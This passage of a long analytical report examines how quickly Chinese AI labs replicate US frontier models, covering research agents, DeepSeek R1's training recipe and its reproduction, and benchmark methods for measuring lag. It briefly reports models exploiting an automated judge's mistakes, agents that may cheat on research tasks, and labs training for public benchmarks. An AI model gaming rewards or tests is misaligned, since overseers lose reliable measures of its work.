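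An agent may cost more or less than an intern, depending on the lab. Each of the two agents in the Kirgis study used less than $1,500 of model credit in six days. Running one continuously at that rate would cost up to $7,500 a month, while a Top Seed intern costs ByteDance about $5,600. The intern is also more likely to write a publishable paper. At OpenAI, where a systems research intern earns about $11,600 a month, the agent already looks cheaper. Agents can also work all night, and their price may well fall. But they use chips too, so a Chinese lab running its own agents would have fewer chips left for experiments.

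Juniors might also move to different work. If agents write the code, a student can spend more time deciding what to test and checking whether an agent has cheated. But Faraday shows that developers can train a model to do some of this supervision too. Falck and colleagues point out that many researchers learn by reproducing other people's results. A lab that gives all such work to agents may therefore be short of experienced people in ten years. The interns Xu met didn't seem worried. Several, at different labs, cheerfully defined artificial general intelligence as the point when AI could replace them.

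However, labs don't all have the same agents. Anthropic's Claude is nominally banned in China, but every Chinese developer Lambert heard discuss the subject mentioned building with it. Some also used tools from Moonshot and Z.ai. So in the spring of 2026, the ban on sales wasn't keeping Chinese researchers from using the best public coding agents, though stricter enforcement could change that. But a company can also use its newest model internally before releasing it, so its own researchers may always have better agents than their rivals.

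Results from Falck and colleagues suggest that the coding agent matters. An early version of Faraday that had learned to direct a small OpenAI model did better when they gave it GPT-5.5 instead. When they trained the same Qwen model without a coding agent, it did worse and its training eventually collapsed. A Chinese lab could build the supervising part of such a system from open-weight models. If it lost access to American models, it would have to use a Chinese model for the coding, and nobody has published a measurement of how much that would slow it down.

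Knowing how to use agents well may also give a lab an advantage. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to take out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If some of that evidence concerns how its researchers work with agents, a rival with the same model would still have to develop those methods itself.

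## How a known method is reproduced: the case of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and kept the method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, two Chinese start-ups released models that scored about as well as o1 in mathematics. One of them, DeepSeek, also published much of its method, and other teams soon tried to reproduce its results. The case therefore covers replication both without a published method and with a partial one.

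### What the announcement told rivals

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the method in a few sentences. A large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and scores kept rising with more RL and more time spent thinking. OpenAI didn't name the algorithm or describe the training data. It cited "competitive advantage" as one reason for showing users only a summary of each chain of thought.

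Rivals could still learn a good deal from what OpenAI released. It published o1-preview's chains of thought for several hard problems, so anyone could see what good ones looked like. Nathan Lambert tried to work out the rest in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, a post on Interconnects. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argued that o1 had learned to search for solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search program. It conceded that outsiders didn't know exactly how o1 worked.

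The news also showed other labs that RL on long chains of thought could bring large gains and was worth trying. OpenAI tested its models on AIME, a US exam for strong high school mathematicians in which every answer is a whole number. With one attempt per problem, its earlier model GPT-4o got 9.3% right, o1-preview got 44.6% and the unfinished full version of o1 got 74.4%.

Suppose a lab has five ideas for improving reasoning, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If the lab tests them one at a time in random order, it will need three months on average to find the right one. If an announcement narrows the list to two, the average falls to a month and a half. The actual time saved may be greater, because a lab that doesn't know whether any of its ideas will work may give up after two or three failures.

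### From o1-preview to R1

Moonshot quickly offered something that sounded similar. It released Kimi Chat Explore, a version of its chatbot that could supposedly "think and reflect", as Jiang reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. According to Longport, an investor news service, the company followed this with a mathematical model in November and a model that reasons about images in December.

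DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview (DeepSeek, 2024). It claimed performance equal to o1-preview's on two mathematics benchmarks and published a chart, much like OpenAI's, showing that scores rose with the length of the reasoning. Unlike OpenAI, it let users read all of the model's reasoning. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the model outperformed o1-preview on only three of six reasoning benchmarks, though AIME was one of them.

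DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 just over an hour later (Zheng, 2025, *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*).

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 0 | 44.6% |
| 12 September 2024 | o1, announced but not released | 0 | 74.4% |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | 52.5% |
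| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 | 79.8% |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | 130 | 77.5% |

The lag depends on which version of o1 counts as the starting point. DeepSeek passed o1-preview's score in 69 days and the full model's September score in 130. But OpenAI had improved o1 by then. The version dated 17 December scored 79.2%, and R1 matched that score 34 days later. None of these lags includes the time OpenAI had spent on o1 before announcing it.

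*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on R1, compares the model with the December version of o1. The two were close in mathematics and contest programming, but o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, 61.7% to 53.3% on a code-editing test, and 47.0% to 30.1% on short factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

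### The R1 recipe

DeepSeek later expanded its paper. The version described here includes safety results from April 2025 and gives settings for R1 and for R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning it had been pre-trained but not post-trained. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to RL because it suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. The training questions had answers that a program could check. The program compared the model's final answer with the known one in mathematics and ran the model's code on a set of tests in programming. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

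The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a further reward for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. The program did not grade the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a second model as a judge here, because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

GRPO, the RL algorithm, then calculated an "advantage" for each attempt:

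Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

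Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This helps explain why the base model matters. If a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts will include at least one success about 93% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁶). If its chance is 1%, that figure falls to about 15%, and most of the computing on such questions is wasted. DeepSeek's early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models failed to improve AIME scores, but the team instead attributes this to the models repeating themselves as their answers grew longer.

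The last step is to update the model. A limit called the clip restricts how much training can change a token's probability before the model writes a new set of attempts. DeepSeek's engineers found this setting crucial, because too tight a limit stops many tokens from contributing to the learning and too loose a limit can make training unstable.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of either. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its reasoning at first but became common after about 8,000 updates.

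R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and applied RL. It then fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples and ran a second round of RL for 1,700 updates. The added stages barely changed the AIME score but raised the score on an instruction-following test from 46.6% to 83.3%.

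DeepSeek estimates that training R1 cost $294,000, assuming it rented its chips at $2 an hour each. The estimate covers the final runs and creating the fine-tuning data, but not pre-training V3-Base, staff or the approaches that failed. Those included tree search, which explores many branching lines of reasoning and had worked well for the game of Go, and rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer.

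### How much R1 owed to o1

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, the algorithm later used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics. The three interns who led that work were later among R1's 18 core contributors, so the team had known the algorithm for about a year when R1 came out. V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024, too early to include anything o1 wrote, though the team acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers from earlier OpenAI models.

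It is less clear whether DeepSeek discovered for itself that enough RL produces long, self-correcting chains of thought. The paper describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small math model that Alibaba released in August 2024. RL raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. DeepSeek writes that it experimented on this model "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model", o1, to make sure the model hadn't seen reasoning data.

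This could mean that the experiments came before o1 or only that the model did. The second reading fits the stated purpose better, because a model that predates o1 cannot have been trained on o1's output, whenever the experiments took place. The results also include scores on the 2025 AIME, so DeepSeek did at least some of the testing after o1 came out.

The rest of the paper suggests that the important results came after the o1-preview announcement. DeepSeek saw large gains from RL only when it moved from small models to three larger ones, with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. The smallest of the three was Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released a week after o1-preview, and the largest was V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The 230-billion-parameter model was older, so DeepSeek could have succeeded with it before the announcement. But a lab whose small models kept failing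 had good reason to drop the idea, and o1's scores justified continuing and paying for larger runs.

Moonshot reached a similar result on the same day, also without tree search or rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek invented GRPO, but RL on checkable answers was already familiar to everyone in the field. Since two labs reproduced the method in 130 days, the published research and OpenAI's announcement were probably enough to work from. The labs may also have learned from each other informally, so the two cases aren't quite independent. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists both labs' models among the efforts to replicate o1.

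R1 counts as a replication of o1's capability because OpenAI had already shown that it was possible. DeepSeek didn't copy o1's algorithm, which OpenAI hadn't published. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much longer R1 would have taken without the announcement of o1.

### Reproducing R1

Teams that wanted to build their own reasoning models now had two papers to work from. A commenter quoted in Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* thought Moonshot's paper gave much more detail on things like hardware and test cases. But DeepSeek had released R1's weights and Moonshot hadn't released k1.5's, and most well-known reproductions followed R1.

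Small versions appeared within days. TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues, used the R1-Zero method to teach small models Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The same month, Hugging Face began Open R1, a public attempt to rebuild the whole process. DeepSeek's expanded paper mentions both as work that R1 inspired. By March, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) was studying the method on a range of open base models.

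Matching DeepSeek's scores on a larger model was harder. DeepSeek had also applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B and reported 47% on AIME 2024. Anyone could download the same base model, so this was a good result to try to reproduce. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University followed the published method and got only 30%.

*DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March, 56 days after R1, describes how the team closed the gap. The team added five changes one at a time and measured the score after each.

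| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain | What the change does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – | – |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | +6 | Ignores answers that hit the length limit |
| + Clip-higher | 38 | +2 | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 | Penalises answers more the closer they get to the limit |
| + Token-level loss | 42 | +1 | Gives tokens in long and short answers equal weight |
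| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 | Replaces questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong |
| DeepSeek's result | 47 | – | – |

The biggest gain came from fixing the problem in the worked example. As a model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt and stops learning from them. If it has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will be all correct. Dynamic sampling discards these groups and draws new questions until the batch is full. This required generating more answers, but the model needed fewer updates, so total training time hardly changed.

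Clip-higher raises the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to almost 1. The model therefore becomes more certain of what it already does, and its attempts at a question end up nearly identical. The ByteDance team raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek's expanded paper gives a clip setting of 10 for R1's first round of RL, which would let the same token go from 0.01 to 0.11. It also credits the researcher Zhibin Gou with the idea of a large clip, so teams that kept the default setting were missing something DeepSeek considered important.

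Two other changes deal with answers that hit the length limit. Plain GRPO treated these as failures, so it penalized the model even when its reasoning was sound. Filtering those answers out added six points. The team then introduced a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until the limit of 20,480. Token-level loss addresses another problem with length. Plain GRPO averages over each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer.

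### What the missing points measure

The 17-point gap between 30 and 47 is the best available measure of what DeepSeek left out, and it amounts to more than a third of DeepSeek's score. The ByteDance team said the R1 paper may have omitted critical details and noted that other groups had run into similar trouble.

But DeepSeek's omissions may not explain all of the 17 points. DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model, so fewer of them would have hit the limit. The two changes for overlong answers, which together added nine points, may partly fix a problem that the ByteDance team's shorter limit made worse. The training data differed too. DeepSeek used mathematics, programming and science questions, while the ByteDance team used about 17,000 mathematics problems.

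The individual gains are also imprecise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth about 3.3 points, and the final lead over DeepSeek, 50 to 47, is less than one problem. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem reduces the effect of luck in any single attempt, but there are still only 30 problems. The order of the changes also matters, because dynamic sampling might have added more or less than eight points if the team had tried it first.

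*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a simpler system that beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model on AIME and two other benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. The system used PPO, an algorithm from 2017, with plain rewards for correct answers and none of DAPO's special techniques.

PPO trains a second model to predict the final reward from each point in an answer. A setting called λ controls how much training relies on those predictions instead of the actual result. DeepSeek had compared GRPO with PPO and found PPO much worse at λ = 0.95, the default in most open software, but nearly as good at λ = 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero used λ = 1 and the simple method worked, but someone who kept the default could easily have concluded that it didn't.

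These teams had matched DeepSeek's score without recovering its exact recipe. Several methods could reach that score, and each depended on a few settings that a short paper could easily leave out. Even the expanded R1 paper doesn't fully account for R1-Zero's training data. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates with 32 questions each, a total of 332,800 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the paper lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one listed.

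DAPO left much less for the next team to guess. ByteDance released the code and the data, with problems rewritten to make their answers easier to check. If a problem's answer was 11 − 2√6, for instance, a language model rewrote the question to ask for 11 + 2 + 6, so the checking program only had to look for 19. ByteDance also explained in the paper what to monitor during a run, such as the length and variety of answers, and warned that small changes in data or settings can have large effects. Some of this is practical knowledge that labs usually keep private.

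The project's leader, Qiying Yu, lists both ByteDance and Tsinghua as affiliations. This is consistent with joint student placements between universities and Chinese labs, though the paper doesn't identify which contributors were students.

*Ring-Zero*, published in July 2026, describes R1-Zero-style RL on a model with a trillion parameters and cites both DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo. About 18 months after one lab's experiment with the method, other teams could run it on an even larger model.

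### Agents in 2026

Mathematical reasoning suits fast replication because checking an answer takes almost no time. Agents are a harder test of replication speed, since checking their work can take much longer.

R1 was weak at agentic tasks. It solved 49.2% of the tasks on a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary version of V3, a much smaller improvement than in mathematics. DeepSeek explained that it had done little RL on such tasks because testing each attempt took so long. R1-Zero produced 8,192 attempts before each set of updates. If testing one attempt takes five minutes, a plausible figure, checking them all takes about 680 hours of machine time. A lab can spread this work across many machines, but it first has to build thousands of software projects that run reliably.

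Moonshot moved to this kind of training in 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) calls the move towards agents a "paradigm shift", away from imitating fixed data and towards learning by acting. A later version, K2 Thinking, scored 93% on a test of using tools in customer service, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex and MiniMax's M2 each scored 87%, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. On a very hard exam where neither model could use tools, it scored 22.3%, behind GPT-5's 26.5%. The next upgrade, K2.5, followed on 27 January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026).

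As with reasoning models, several Chinese labs reached a similar level with agents at about the same time, and the algorithms were publicly known. But agents had no single announcement like o1's, so there is no obvious date from which to measure the lag. In mathematics, a rival could compare scores on one exam, but a good score on a customer service test doesn't show that a model can handle other long tasks.

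Supplying tasks has also become a bigger part of the work. A competitor who reads that V4.1-Flash's gains came from better data and environments knows what to work on, but still has to build the environments.

### Where the time went

The final training runs were among the fastest steps. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 took about 80 more, for a total of less than 12 of the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Once DeepSeek had published the method, getting a small demonstration to work was also quick, as TinyZero showed.

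Making the method work on a larger model took longer. The ByteDance team finished its paper within eight weeks of R1's release, but it already had the RL software, verl, which ByteDance researchers had published in September 2024, and a base model that was free to download from Alibaba. A team without either would have needed more time or would have had to use what others had built, as many did.

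The base model was probably the slowest part to produce from scratch. DeepSeek could train R1-Zero in just over a week only because it already had V3, which it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A rival that knew every setting in the R1 paper but had only a 7-billion-parameter model would have run into the same failures DeepSeek did at first. Open weights removed that obstacle for anyone willing to start from another developer's model.

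## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the lag is measured

Two Chinese labs matched o1's mathematics scores within months, but one exam can't show how far behind a model is overall. In broader comparisons made in 2026, estimates of the Chinese lag range from about one month to a year. Analysts use different tests and different methods for converting a gap in scores into a gap in months.

### From scores to months

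scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A statistical fit then finds the capability that best explains all of a model's scores. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and a model with a capability of 158 would score 83%.

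Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 157.33. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had taken the US lead on 5 February with 156.22, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March with 158.55 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April with 161.71. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June with 162.48. No US leader scored exactly 157.33, so the lag depends on when the US frontier is taken to have reached K3's level. The table gives four possible values for the lag.

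| Starting date for the lag | Date | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the last US leader that K3 outscores | 5 February | 5.3 months |
| US trend line reaches 157.33 | About 10 February | 5.1 months |
| A US model first leads K3 by more than one point | 5 March | 4.4 months |
| A US model is first significantly better than K3 | Probably 23 April | 2.8 months |

The last of these methods favors the follower most. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counts the follower as level with the leader if it beats the leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. K3's 90% interval is 154.7 to 159.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro's is 156.1 to 161.2, so K3 would almost certainly count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which led until 23 April.

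An analyst can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it depends less on when a lab releases a model, though it can hide a real break in the trend. In July 2026 it gave a lag of 6.1 months, while comparison with the nearest US models gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Both results used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. The later revision to 157.3 equals about a month and a half of progress at the US frontier's current pace of 14 points a year.

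### How release dates move the lag

On 15 July, the day before K3 came out, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with a score of 153.55. The top US score had first exceeded that by more than one point on 11 December 2025, so China was 7.1 months behind. K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months the next day. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 5.9 months by 1 September, because no Chinese lab had released a better model.

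When the US model Fable 5 came out in June, the gap in points grew but the lag in months stayed the same, because the US frontier had passed the best Chinese model long before. The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese model launches, so an average over many days is more informative than the launch-day figure.

These calculations start with the follower's current score and find the date when the leader had a similar one. The replication lag is instead counted from the leader's release. The table shows this lag, calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, and includes only Chinese models that scored at least as high as the leader's model.

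| US leader | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |
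| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September | Over 5.9 months |

Chinese labs took seven months to match o1 across the whole index, even though DeepSeek's R1 had matched it in mathematics within weeks. Small differences in scores also affect the measured lag. Kimi K2 Thinking came within one point of o3 in November 2025, and counting that as a match would cut o3's lag from 9.4 months to 6.7. The recent lags look shorter, but an average that left out GPT-5.4 Pro would be too low, because nobody had matched that model yet.

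### The main estimates

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. It calculated the lag for every day in that period, treating models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

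Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The capability gap averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The best open-weight models in that period were all Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of China with the United States.

At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9), not four. Most of the difference comes from the generous rule for ties. Epoch AI says the lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The remaining month or so probably comes from comparing a smooth trend with actual releases, because the leading score stays level until the next release and Epoch AI counts from the last day the matched model was still in front, not from the day it came out. Both published figures are therefore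 correct, but "four months" means the time since the open model was last plausibly level with the frontier.

Comparing the four-month figure with the earlier seven-month figure also doesn't show that China caught up, because the two calculations treat ties differently. Epoch AI's earlier comparison of open and closed models, for January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months, so on that measure the lag had grown slightly.

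CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind leading US models. CAISI estimates capability from many tests, using a formula in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability and the task's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

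CAISI judged V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, and Epoch AI agrees, scoring V4 at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. V4 came out 8.5 months after GPT-5, but only 6.5 months after GPT-5 lost the lead to GPT-5 Pro. Analysts who agree about V4's capability could therefore report lags two months apart, depending on which date they count from. By Epoch AI's scores, V4 wasn't China's best model, since Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier and scored 151.0.

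CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, though it gives no lag in months itself. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind in a 2026 report translated on 虎嗅网.

The lowest estimates come from the Artificial Analysis Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 found K3 to be 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when comparing it with the nearest US models, and 2.9 months behind when using trend lines.

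| Source | Models compared | Period | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if ties don't count |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, calculated from release dates | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
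| scaling01, using the ECI | Kimi K3 and US | July 2026 | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis Index | Kimi K3 and US | July 2026 | 1.2 to 2.9 months |

### Why percentages mislead

Stanford University's AI Index put the US lead at 2.7% in March 2026, based on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The gap was 39 rating points. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so the leader's expected share of wins is:

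1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

A 39-point gap in Arena ratings means that people would prefer the US model's answer in about 56% of comparisons, a small but real advantage. Expressing the gap as 2.7% is not meaningful, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. That percentage implies ratings of roughly 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the US model would still win 56% of the time, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

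Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence calculate a different percentage, using scores from LiveBench, which tests models on questions and tasks. They found that Chinese models trailed US ones by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the gap was 3%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4.

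A percentage gap between test scores is meaningful, but it tends to shrink as both models approach full marks. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150, models with ECI scores of 150 and 158 get 50% and 83%, so the follower's score is 40% lower. If both models gain 14 ECI points over a year, they get 94% and 99%, and the follower's score is only about 5% lower, even though it is still 8 ECI points behind.

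Some of the narrowing on LiveBench is probably real, since K3 also reduced the ECI gap from 8.9 points to 5.2. But the 3% figure makes the models look closer than they are. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model seven months behind would be nearly two doublings behind, so it could handle tasks about a quarter as long (0.5^(7/3.6) ≈ 0.26). This assumes that the seven-month lag on general benchmarks also applies to long tasks.

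Suppose the leader can handle four-hour tasks and the follower one-hour tasks. About seven months later, the leader can handle 16-hour tasks and the follower four-hour ones. The lag is still about seven months, but the difference in task length has grown from three hours to 12. A government preparing for a particular capability to become widely available needs to know the lag in months, while a customer with a two-day job cares more about what each model can finish.

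The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. A model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader's if task length doubled every seven months, but only a quarter as long if it doubled every three and a half. Epoch AI found that the frontier on the ECI rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since then, so a seven-month lag has grown from 3.5 points to about 8.

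In hacking, a short lag has come with a large gap in performance. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in this field to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. But GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5, which was already available, solved 71%. US models had improved quickly in those four months.

### What biases the measures

Labs can train for particular benchmarks, which raises their scores on those tests more than it improves the model generally. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which it had fixed in advance. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another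 programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by much more on a private software test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which is private, they scored 44% and 78%. Epoch AI also notes evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers train harder for the public ones.

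But training for benchmarks may not explain the whole difference. V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, scoring an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. PortBench may test skills that Chinese models lack. A fairer check would compare scores on old and new versions of the same kind of test, with the new questions kept private.

The measured lag also depends on which subjects are tested. In contest mathematics, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test can no longer show much difference between good models. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, according to scaling01. But on a test of writing fast code for AI chips, K3 was level with Fable 5, which was released 37 days earlier. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a different weighting would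 produce a different lag.

Longer tasks expose larger differences. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best US models reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. These few tests cover only hacking, so they can't give an overall lag.

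Unreleased models also bias the comparison, though they affect the gap in points more than the lag in months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been able to use it, or perhaps an earlier version, since 24 February. scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, nearly five points above the best model publicly available on 24 February. Counting Mythos Preview from that date would lengthen K3's lag only from 4.4 to 4.7 months, because GPT-5.4 Pro, which also scores above K3, was released nine days later. The true effect could be larger, since GPT-5.4 Pro must also have existed before its release. Chinese labs may hold models back as well, but scaling01 thinks US labs do more safety testing, which could add about a month to the real lag.

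CAISI switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so its results may overstate what those models can do for ordinary users. Tests with the safeguards on can understate the US models' ability, because the models may refuse some tasks. Settings also affect Chinese models' scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai.

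### The newest models

DeepSeek's own results put V4.1 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But Franzen (2026) reports in the technology news site VentureBeat that early outside tests suggested good performance for the price, not a clear lead in capability. V4.1 Flash's sixth place on LiveBench is consistent with this.

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested them on 206 difficult tasks in fields including chip design, finance, biology and software. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 10.9%. No Chinese model can therefore have scored more than about 56% of the top score, although Alibaba and Moonshot also released new models that month.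 The US lead may be larger than these scores suggest, because safeguards stopped GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 from attempting some tasks.

These results can't be converted into months yet, because GDPx only appeared on 1 November and has no long record of earlier leading models. The top score on launch day was 12%, so the frontier on this test moved a long way in less than four weeks. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

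If the US frontier has kept rising along Epoch AI's trend line, at 14 points a year, its ECI was about 168.8 at the start of December 2026. A Chinese model would then need an ECI of about 160.7 to be seven months behind, which is more than three points above Kimi K3's score.

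## How know-how spreads through papers, open weights and model outputs

A lab that is seven months behind can learn from other labs by reading their papers, downloading their models, or training on those models' answers. Each of these channels passes on something different, and in 2026 governments and companies in both China and the US moved to restrict them.

### Papers and technical reports

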